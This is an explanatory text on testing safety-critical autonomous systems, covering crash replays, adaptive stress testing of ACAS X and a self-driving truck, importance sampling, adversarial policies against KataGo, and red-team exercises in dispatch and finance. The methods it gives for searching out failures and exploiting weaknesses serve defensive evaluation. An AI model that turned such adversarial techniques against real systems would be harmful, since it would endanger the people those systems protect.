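Suppose a firm buys 200,000 shares of a $50 stock that has 2% daily volatility and trades 5 million shares a day. The purchase is 4% of the daily volume and pushes the price up by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, which is 0.2% or 10 cents. If the price climbs along the same curve while the firm is buying, the average extra cost is two-thirds of that, about 6.7 cents a share or $13,300 in total. A replay at recorded prices leaves this cost out, so a strategy that appears to earn 5 cents a share, or $10,000, would lose about $3,300 in live trading.

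*Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests a trading algorithm in a replay that assumes its orders can be filled without taking trades from anyone else. This assumption does less harm when the orders are small. The paper calls it mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading, but strained at 6.9%.

The closed-loop alternative is to simulate the other traders. Balch and colleagues filled an artificial market with simple automated traders, but warned that it was unclear whether such markets were realistic. More recent simulators learn from streams of real orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues injected large orders into five such models for five Nasdaq stocks, and prices responded in every case. The response grew faster with order size than the square-root law predicts, with exponents of 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5. Prices also did not recover after the order ended,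 whereas in real markets the effect falls to about half its peak. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) adds an explicit feedback rule to a simpler model and reproduces both the rise and a partial recovery.

The first stage of Nigmatulin and colleagues' benchmark checks how the market behaves when nobody intervenes. An unmodified replay passed this stage even though its prices could not respond to orders.

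### The Chandler crashes

In 2021 Waymo replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where its driverless taxis operated. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes the study as the first of its kind from an autonomous-driving company.

Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed too much. They then excluded roles that Waymo's car could not reasonably take, such as those of motorcyclists, pedestrians and heavy lorries. They also excluded crashes on roads that lacked a suitable map or had a speed limit above 45 mph, which left 72.

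In each crash, the researchers identified an *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, and usually a *responder*, who had to react to it. These labels do not assign legal fault. The researchers ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with the Waymo software.

| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
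| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The four less severe collisions all involved a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. The reduction in the risk of serious injury varied widely among these four, from 11% down to 0.7% in one but only from 48% to 37% in another.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. Its staff did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. This is an important safeguard because small changes to a vehicle's speed or position can determine whether a simulated crash happens. Waymo's researchers were responsible for everything else, including the simulator and the method of placing the Waymo car in the scene. They timed the car's arrival so that it would collide with the other vehicle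 if neither reacted. Otherwise, the Waymo car might have reached the junction after the danger had passed just by obeying the speed limit.

The other driver never reacted in these simulations. The researchers call this assumption conservative because real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash, and in most of these cases it probably is. The simulations also left out most surrounding traffic and assumed average sensor performance. Some of the junction collisions were avoided so narrowly that slightly different timing could have led to a crash.

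The perfect score for initiators is less informative than it looks because many of the original drivers ran a red light, failed to give way or drifted out of their lane, errors that Waymo designs its software to avoid. It confirms that the software followed its rules in these scenes, but it does not cover mistakes that only a machine would make. The responder results are more informative, but they compare the software only with drivers who crashed, and a typical attentive driver might also have avoided many of these collisions.

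### Comparisons with an attentive driver

Waymo researchers have since used the Chandler reconstructions to compare the company's software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). In 16 simulated conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. The model driver prevented 10 collisions and reduced the risk by 84%.

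The lead in collisions prevented comes from two cases. The model driver's score suggests that much of the software's advantage over the people in the original crashes came from paying attention. But no real person is always attentive, so the model sets a higher standard than ordinary driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* also has the model drive as the Waymo car did until the conflict starts, and excludes cases in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The test therefore compares only emergency responses and doesn't measure any benefit from the software's careful driving beforehand.

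At Nuro, another self-driving company, Roy-Singh and colleagues simulate many human reaction times and braking strengths, then weight each result by its probability. If 90% of drivers would react in time to avoid the rear-end collision described earlier, that scene counts as 0.1 of a collision.

Researchers tested the method on 82 recorded conflicts, 17 of which had ended in a collision. Using a range of driver reactions, it predicted 17.15 collisions, while a model in which the responding driver never braked predicted 34. The close match depends on the mix of cases. The method predicted 12.6 collisions in the scenes where one had occurred and 4.6 in the others, so the two errors almost cancelled out. They should cancel out when crashes and near misses appear in realistic proportions, and the researchers had chosen these cases to be representative. In a set of dashcam videos with far more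 crashes, the method predicted about 79 collisions when there had been 131. The model without reactions came closer, at 141.

The Nuro team then put its own software in the responder's place in 205 reconstructed scenes. The software had 26 collisions, compared with 103 for the original drivers and about 68 for the modelled ones. The apparent improvement is therefore about fourfold over the original drivers, but 2.6-fold over the modelled ones. Nuro built the software, the simulator and the model of human drivers, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

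A replay study only forecasts performance on the road. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo's researchers, similarly calls on-road performance the gold standard. Waymo now has some on-road evidence. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. This is encouraging, but most such crashes are not fatal, so it does not directly confirm the Chandler results.

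### Building a case library

Developers collect rare cases into a library and test each new version of the system on them. A self-driving car company can most easily replay its own incidents, such as safety driver takeovers, collisions and complaints, because its vehicles recorded the sensor data. For a trading firm, the equivalents are days when an algorithm breached a limit or the market moved violently.

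Near misses are more common than crashes, and in each one someone managed to avoid a collision. Herbers (2026), in *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data*, analysed nearly 3,000 crashes and near-crashes from recordings of everyday driving and picked out those in which something blocked the view or another road user behaved unpredictably. Her analysis suggests that automated systems may struggle with blind bends, hidden pedestrians and lane changes in traffic.

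Public crash records cover far more driving than one company's fleet, but they seldom contain sensor data, so engineers have to rebuild the scene. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) automates much of this work. The software takes a US government crash report, retrieves the road layout from an online map and uses a language model to infer where the vehicles started. Salsabil and Elbaum produced 52 simulated crashes this way. The inferred details are only plausible guesses, which is less of a problem for creating a hard test than for deciding what would have happened in that particular crash.

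Developers also have to choose between local and national crash records. A local set like Chandler's matches the roads where the system will operate, but it is small and may lack types of crashes that have not yet happened there. A national set is larger but includes roads and driving habits the system may never encounter.

Finally, engineers can edit recorded events. *CounterScene* (2026) takes a scene that ended safely, identifies the vehicle whose caution prevented a crash and removes that caution, so that a vehicle that gave way when merging, for example, now pulls out. *CrashAgent* (2025) rebuilds reported crashes and adds new road users to them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generates crashes in which drivers notice the danger and react. Their response times and braking are closer to those in real crashes than those generated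 by competing methods. Engineers learn little about the software from a crash that nobody could avoid, so they need to check edited cases. Running the attentive-driver model on each case would help identify these crashes.

### What the library leaves out, and tuning to the rest

A library of recordings, however large, holds only events that have happened and been recorded. Even fatal crashes can be left out, as 15 of Chandler's 107 were for lack of records. Less serious crashes are often missing too. Roy-Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that 32% of injuries on US roads occur in unreported crashes. Records of crashes by human drivers also provide little information about failures specific to software, or about how people will behave around driverless cars. Edited variants extend the library somewhat, but they tend to stay close to the original events.

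The other bias comes from using the library repeatedly. When a version fails a case, developers change the software until it passes. The pass rate rises even if the change helps only in that exact situation. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that judging their software on the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting its design to those crashes. Waymo therefore considers adding every collision it observes to a larger library, which contained thousands of scenarios by 2021.

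Developers can reduce this bias by holding some cases back for testing. If a version passes 99% of the cases its developers worked on but only 90% of equally hard cases they had never seen, much of the improvement probably comes from tuning to the familiar cases. Developers should divide the library by original event, so that they don't develop on one variant of a crash and test on another. They also need to replace the held-out cases periodically, because each result that influences a design decision makes those cases a little less independent.

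Engineers can also vary the replays, for example by making the pedestrian step out a quarter of a second earlier, moving a parked van or lengthening the other driver's reaction time. A system that passes the original case but fails many close variants has probably learned a narrow fix. Both checks make a high pass rate more credible for the kinds of event in the library, but they help little with unrecorded kinds, which testers have to search for.

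## Automated search for failures

Engineers can use a program to search for failures that no case library contains. The program sets the conditions of a simulated run, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements. It then measures how close the system came to failing and uses the result to choose the next conditions.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks for such a program. Below, *x* is the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, and *p*(*x*) is its probability under the *disturbance model*, which describes how likely each disturbance is in reality.

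*Falsification* means finding any *x* that makes the system fail. One example is enough, however far-fetched. This is useful early in development, but in many settings some failure always exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it.

*Most-likely-failure analysis* finds the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*). This focuses engineers on failures they might plausibly see in use rather than on freak events.

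*Failure probability estimation* means working out how often the system fails when disturbances occur as often as they do in reality:

*P*<sub>fail</sub> = E[1{the run fails}]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over runs drawn from the disturbance model. Anyone deciding whether to approve a system needs to know this average, which is the probability of failure. It can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failing sequence. If that sequence has a probability of one in a billion, but a million other failing sequences are about as likely, the system fails about once in a thousand runs.

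A search goes faster if the rule for judging failure also scores runs that did not fail. One such score is called *robustness*. For the aircraft separation rule given earlier, the robustness at any moment is the larger of *d*<sub>h</sub> − 500 and *d*<sub>v</sub> − 100, in feet, and the score for the run is the lowest value it reaches. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically score +50. At 90 feet vertically they score −10, which is a failure. A search program can therefore treat a run scoring +50 as more promising than one scoring +2,000.

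### Why random runs seldom fail

Ideally, a tester would draw examples from the distribution of failures alone:

*p*(*x* | fail) ∝ 1[fail] × *p*(*x*)

This distribution gives every safe sequence a probability of zero and keeps the failing ones in proportion to how likely they are. Sampling from it would produce realistic failures, with the more likely ones appearing more often. But nobody knows in advance which sequences fail, and turning the proportions into actual probabilities requires dividing by *P*<sub>fail</sub>, which is also unknown.

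The simplest approach is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws sequences at random from *p*(*x*), runs them all and keeps the failures. With enough runs, the failures follow the right distribution, but this can take an enormous number of runs. Suppose a truck collides only if its sensors place another vehicle more than one standard deviation too far to the left in ten consecutive readings. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each such reading is unremarkable, with a probability of about 0.16, but ten in a row have a probability of 0.16<sup>10</sup>, or roughly one in 100 million. A program that chooses the errors can produce the whole sequence directly instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

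*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports results from random sampling on four simulated systems that failed between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, a tester would expect only one to three failures. The resulting estimates of the failure probability were wrong by 28% to 81% on average, depending on the system.

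### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's actions are the disturbances it applies to the system.

At each time step, the agent picks a disturbance, such as a half-metre error in a measured position. The simulator applies it, the system under test responds, and the simulated world advances one step. The agent receives a reward after each step, and over many runs it shifts towards the disturbances that led to the most reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as follows.

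| Moment in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | Logarithm of the disturbance's probability |
| End of the run, system failed | Fixed bonus of zero or more |
| End of the run, system did not fail | −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. If the noise follows a bell curve, an error of *z* standard deviations lowers the agent's reward by *z*²/2 compared with no error. One error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5, whereas three errors of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 in total. If either would cause a collision, the agent gets a higher reward with the three small errors, which are about 20 times (*e*³) as likely.

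The miss distance is usually how close the vehicles or aircraft came to each other. A run that ends with a gap of 2 metres loses 2 points and one that ends with a gap of 50 metres loses 50, so the agent can learn from near misses before it has caused a failure. The penalty for a safe ending also has to be large compared with the step rewards, or the agent can score best by injecting the most ordinary noise and never causing a failure.

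Some simulators do not reveal their internal state, which makes it hard for the agent to know what point the simulation has reached. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the agent choose random seeds, the numbers that determine all the random draws in a simulation. Repeating the same seeds returns the simulator to the same point, from which the agent can try something else. It also lets engineers reproduce any failure exactly.

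### The ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The agency supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the researchers could not inspect the logic. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft broke the separation rule above. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory.

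The researchers drew starting positions for 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data. The agent found a near mid-air collision in 18 of these encounters. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time found none. In another 100 encounters, three aircraft started at equal spacing around a circle and flew towards its centre, and the agent found near mid-air collisions in 25. The remaining encounters in both sets may have been safe, or the search may have missed the failures in them.

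Many of the two-aircraft failures involved bad timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to the first advisory. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed the advisory too late. Other failures required very fast turns, a sudden dive towards the other aircraft or a pilot who first manoeuvred against the advisory. The researchers judged most of these extremely rare in practice.

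The three-aircraft encounters produced a more useful finding. The systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the advisories gave them the same climb rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

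The researchers also compared the two systems by running them in parallel simulators with the same seeds. They rewarded the agent for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. They kept the ten best sequences for each of 2,700 two-aircraft starting positions, 27,000 in all.

| System that failed | System that stayed safe | Failures found | Starting positions involved |
|---|---|---|---|
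| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X performed better than TCAS, as it did in large random simulations. In the largest, with 75 million encounters, its probability of a near mid-air collision was 17% lower than that of TCAS. The ratio of 39 to 28 does not measure the difference in risk, however, because the agent was searching for failures and often found several from the same starting position. The search was more useful for explaining where ACAS X was weaker. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS in some encounters, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

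These results depend on what the simulator allowed to vary. Its pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly after a fixed delay, and its sensors had no noise. The search therefore could not find failures that began with a pilot responding late or weakly, although real pilots often do. The simulator also left out the effect of the earlier traffic advisory, which warns crews about nearby aircraft, so it probably made sudden dives look more likely than they are.

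### A commercial trucking system

Most published demonstrations on cars used simple driving software that crashes fairly easily. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system instead. Some of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the study. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a motorway. The search could change only where the truck's software perceived the nearest vehicle to be.

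The disturbance model was a bell curve centred on zero, with errors that grow with distance. Its standard deviations were

*σ*<sub>x</sub> = 0.02*x* + 1 along the road

*σ*<sub>y</sub> = 0.00625*y* + 0.2 across the road

A vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side has a typical position error of 2 metres along the road and about 22 centimetres across it. Warner and colleagues treat these values as the largest errors that a safety specification would permit, rather than measuring them on a real sensor. They argue that any sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but less convincing for their pattern, because a real sensor may make the same error for several seconds or stop detecting a vehicle altogether, and a limit on the standard deviation does not rule out either.

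The researchers used *diffusion-based failure sampling* alongside adaptive stress testing. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into new examples that resemble their training data. Here the examples are sequences of sensor errors. The method starts with random sequences, runs them and scores each by how close the truck came to the other vehicle. It then trains the diffusion model on the most dangerous 30%, generates new sequences and repeats the process. Because the method learns a distribution of dangerous sequences, it should be less likely to settle on a single way of causing a crash.

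| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing time | Cloud cost per collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | 26.2 hours | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | About 3% | 3.9 hours | $0.518 | −1,491 |

These figures leave out the 1,000 training runs each search needed first. With training included, adaptive stress testing cost about $17 in cloud computing and diffusion-based sampling about $20, whereas random simulation cost about $31 and found nothing. The researchers also tried 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each. Both searches were still cheap, but a team starting from scratch should expect thousands of runs rather than hundreds.

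Diffusion-based sampling found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were much more likely, with log-probabilities similar to those of ordinary random runs. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure. Its penalty for runs that did not end in a collision may partly explain why it missed these likelier ones. During tuning, smaller penalties led to fewer but generally likelier collisions. The agent also added unnecessary errors. It had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left to cause a crash, but it first shifted it to the right, which made the sequence less likely.

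Adaptive stress testing also kept finding much the same crash, a problem engineers call *mode collapse*. Warner and colleagues analysed 300 of its failures with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in a large dataset. The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern every time, while the errors along the road varied more and fell into three groups. Hundreds of collisions may therefore reveal only a few weaknesses. The researchers turned the groups into three typical error sequences, which reproduced collisions in every scenario they tried. Developers could keep these sequences as regression tests to check that a later version of the software has fixed the weakness.

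Nine of the 300 diffusion runs ended in a collision, and another ten were near misses. Warner and colleagues classed four of the collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. They classed the other five as planner failures, because the truck could have braked hard enough but did not.

Developers would naturally start with the five planner failures, but the four others are also worth examining, because a collision can count as unavoidable when the software reacted too late. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A truck closing on a car at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 5 metres per second squared when the gap is 10 metres. If it does nothing for 0.3 seconds, the gap shrinks to 7 metres and the required braking rises above 7 metres per second squared.

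None of the percentages in the table is a real-world failure rate. The 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause collisions. In the tuning runs, raising its learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share of collisions from 96% to 3%, with no change to the driving software. The 3% from diffusion-based sampling comes from sequences the method selected for being dangerous. Even the 0% from random simulation applies only to one scenario, with assumed sensor noise, in a simulator the researchers did not compare with a real truck. It also does not rule out occasional failures, since a system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a one-in-seven chance of completing 2,000 runs without a failure.

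### From failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling can turn the results of a biased search into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester draws disturbances from a *proposal distribution*, *q*(*x*), that produces failures more often than reality does. Each result then gets a weight that corrects for this:

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

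In a hypothetical example, a car's camera encounters severe glare in one of every 10,000 approaches to a crossing. A tester simulates 1,000 approaches and adds severe glare to half of them. The car hits a pedestrian in 100 of the 500 runs with glare and in none of the others.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate in the test | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Weight of a run with glare | 0.0001 / 0.5 | 0.0002 |
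| Estimated rate in use | 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 | 0.00002 |

The estimate is 2 collisions in 100,000 approaches, so random simulation would need 50,000 runs to produce one on average. But the estimate relies on the disturbance model's figure of one in 10,000 for glare, which the test does not check. If the car operates in a city where glare affects one approach in 1,000, the true rate is ten times higher, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

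The estimate can also be wrong when the tester does too few runs in conditions where failures occur. Suppose the same car also hits a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 approaches without glare, for an unrelated reason. The true rate is then about 12 in 100,000, six times the estimate. There is a 95% chance that the 500 runs without glare contain no such collision. If they contain one, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to roughly 200 in 100,000, which is far too high. The estimate is right on average over many repeated tests, but a single test will almost certainly be wrong. If the tester never runs approaches without glare, the estimate is wrong even on average.

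Delecki and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiments. One of their four systems balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or right. A common method of choosing the proposal distribution learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, and underestimated the failure rate by 54%. Another method underestimated the failure rate of an aircraft collision-avoidance system by 91%. Their own method chooses disturbances according to the system's current state, and its average bias was 6% or less on all four systems. They could measure this bias because they had estimated the true failure rates from 10 million random runs. That check is impractical for a slow simulator or a much rarer failure, where importance sampling would be most useful.

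The correlation between errors over time is especially easy to get wrong in a disturbance model. The ten leftward errors described earlier had a probability of one in 100 million because the model treated each error as independent of the last. If one truck in 1,000 leaves the workshop with a sensor that points slightly to the left, the same ten errors will occur on that truck all the time. Despite its title, the trucking study does not estimate a failure probability, and its noise model would be a weak basis for such an estimate.

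### Variety, and failures that exist only in the simulator

An automated search can find failures that are caused by faults in the simulator rather than in the system under test. In the track tests described earlier, more than a third of the simulated failures did not recur with a real car, even though those scenarios did not come from a program trained to cause crashes. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats simulator results as useful but biased evidence. Its method runs the simulator on a wide range of scenarios, runs a small number of tests on the real or more realistic system, and uses those test results to correct the predictions of where that system will fail.

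The hints are more useful when the two systems agree more closely. One experiment used an open-loop replay of driving scenes, which takes less computation, to guide testing in a closed-loop simulation. Among the failures, the correlation between the replay and the method's predictions for the closed-loop test was only about 0.15, so the replay helped very little. In another experiment, with real street images and synthetic copies of them, the correlation was about 0.5 and the improvement was clearer.

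Parashar and colleagues also measured how seeking variety affects the number of failures found. On the street images, a version of their method that searched only for predicted failures found one in 32% of its tests. The full version, which also favours unfamiliar scenarios, found one in only 24%, but its failures were spread much more widely, with a coverage score of 0.78 rather than 0.48. Developers who want to fix as many different faults as possible would probably prefer the full version.

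### Worst-case opponents

Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely disturbances, but a tester can drop the penalty and train an opponent to make the system fail by any permitted means. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a simulated self-driving car behind a vehicle that brakes suddenly. The surrounding vehicles were trained to cause collisions, but moves that broke traffic rules were blocked. The car's collision rate rose from 5% to 85%. Unlike ordinary drivers, the surrounding vehicles could share information and coordinate against the car. The result therefore shows that the car's driving policy was exploitable, but gives little idea of how often it would crash among ordinary drivers.

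Rules alone may not make an opponent realistic. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of ship collision avoidance in which the hostile ship adjusted its course so often that it chased its target in ways no real ship would. A later version let the ship choose a new waypoint only after reaching the last one, and every waypoint had to bring it closer to its destination. Its movements became more plausible, but the ship caused only near-collisions. Sitorus and colleagues now use several hostile ships at once to put more pressure on the system.

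The best-known demonstration of a worst-case opponent comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary could also query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

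Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked the attack with a fixed rule and repeated the search. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, apparently before KataGo detected the threat. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

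The adversary played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, so it would rarely have encountered this trap. Its strength against normal opponents therefore did not reveal the weakness. A search for likely failures might have missed it too, because a disturbance model built from ordinary games would assign very low probabilities to the adversary's strange moves.

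*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences against the weakness, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

| Defence | Result against new or retrained adversaries |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%, but retraining it with 8% of the defence's computing power raised this to 92% |
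| Nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender | One new adversary won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another | The ring attack still worked |

The second defence made KataGo harder to beat when it searched further ahead. Against the final defender at a very high search setting, the last adversary in the series won 42% of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which human players can easily learn to recognise. The program had learned to handle the failures it was trained on but not the general pattern, much as developers can tune driving software to a library of crashes. A fair test of a repair therefore needs a new search against the repaired version.

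Whether a tester should use likely disturbances or a worst-case opponent depends on what could cause the system to fail. Rain and sensor noise do not adapt to a car's software, so their probabilities matter and a realistic disturbance model is worth building. In trading or military use, an opponent can study the system and repeat whatever works. The ring attack was simple enough for human experts to learn and use against several Go programs without a computer's help, so the rarity of such a weakness in normal play offers very little protection.

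## Red-team exercises with human attackers

In a red-team exercise, people follow agreed rules while trying to make a system fail. They can target its operators and procedures as well as its software, whereas a search program can vary only what its simulator contains. The ACAS X search, for example, could make simulated pilots turn or dive, but it could not test whether a caller could persuade someone in a maintenance office to give out a password. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

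### A constructed example: false calls during a storm

This exercise and its results are fictional. A city's ambulance service uses software that ranks waiting emergency calls by urgency and proposes an ambulance for each. Dispatchers can overrule the software. The service wants to know whether someone making false calls on a busy night could delay help for real patients.

The organisers first set the scope, which includes the software, the dispatchers, their supervisor and the written procedures for busy periods, but not the public telephone network, which needs a different kind of test. They then decide that the attackers will know the centre's procedures as well as a former employee would, but will have no login and can act only by telephone. Attackers with the source code might find more, but the exercise would then no longer test what someone without inside access could do.

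False calls to a working emergency line could delay a real ambulance. The organisers therefore use a copy of the system in a training room, with no connection to the public network or the crews' radios. Off-duty dispatchers volunteer to operate it. A controller can stop the exercise with a code word, and must do so if a message leaves the room or a participant becomes distressed.

The controller feeds events to the dispatchers from a timed script.

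| Minute | Event | What the organisers want to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Actors start to read out calls recorded during a real storm | How the crew copes with an ordinary surge |
| 20 | The attackers may start making false calls | Whether anyone notices, and how soon |
| 35 | Two ambulances break down | Whether the software and dispatchers adjust |
| 50 | A caller posing as a senior manager demands priority for one patient | Whether staff follow the procedure under pressure |
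| 75 | The false calls stop but the storm continues | How long the service takes to recover |

For each attempt, an observer records the time, the attacker's aim, the software's version and output, the dispatcher's response and the result. The record has to include failed attempts, because nobody can calculate the success rate without them.

The service sets a pass mark beforehand. Of the 24 real top-priority calls in the script, no more than two may wait over two minutes for an ambulance to be assigned. A separate crew handles the same storm without false calls, to show how much delay the storm alone causes.

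| Run | Top-priority calls that waited over two minutes |
|---|---|
| Storm only | 1 of 24 |
| Storm with false calls | 7 of 24 |
| After the repair, same false calls | 2 of 24 |
| After the repair, new attackers | 4 of 24 |

The record points to the combination of two rules, each sensible on its own. When more than ten calls are waiting, dispatchers may skip the call-back they normally use to check a doubtful call. The software ranks calls with missing details as urgent, as a precaution. During the storm, vague false calls therefore went to the front of the queue and nobody checked them. The software would have passed if tested alone, because its designers intended it to rank such calls as urgent.

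To fix the weakness, the service requires a short call-back for vague calls, even during a surge. It then retests with crews who have not heard the false calls before. The repaired system meets the pass mark against the original attack but fails against new attackers. The service would have missed this failure if it had repeated only the original calls.

### Tests on live financial systems

European financial firms accept more risk by letting hired attackers target the systems they use for daily business. The method comes from the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' computer systems, requires these tests at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*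 (2025) sets the detailed rules and limits the requirement to firms whose importance and technical maturity justify the risk.

Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because the security staff, or blue team, would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack. The dispatchers in the storm exercise had volunteered for it, so they may have done better than an unsuspecting crew.

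An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how, then proposes scenarios. The firm chooses at least three, one of which may be speculative. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers to achieve. At a trading firm, a flag might be the ability to change an algorithm's order limits. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two or more testers with at least two years each.

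The attackers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, destroy equipment without permission or attack systems outside the test's scope. TIBER-EU contracts should also forbid blackmail, threats and bribery. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage.

Unlike testers, real attackers can spend months preparing and ignore the law. To compensate, the control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. The testers can then examine the inner defences even if the outer ones held. Anything they find afterwards shows what an attacker could do with that access, so the report has to list each leg-up to let readers tell these findings from those the testers made without help.

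| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparation and scope | Up to 6 months |
| Intelligence and scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and joint exercises | Up to 10 weeks |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks |

The testers log all their actions. Afterwards, they and the blue team go through the attack step by step, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders noticed. They also discuss or try attacks the testers did not get to, which the framework calls "purple teaming". The firm then writes a repair plan that gives the root cause of each weakness and names the staff responsible for fixing it.

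A test that uses all the time allowed takes more than a year. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots", and a firm that recalibrates a trading algorithm monthly would go through 36 versions between tests three years apart. The ECB does not give a pass or fail. The authority signs an attestation that the firm ran the test properly, which the firm can receive even if the attackers achieved every objective. The method also concentrates on break-ins and disruption. A trading algorithm could be well protected against intruders and still make bad decisions when someone places misleading orders through the market.

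CBEST, a similar UK programme, also uses live systems, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The Bank's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. This total shows that attackers seldom depended on a single lucky success, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

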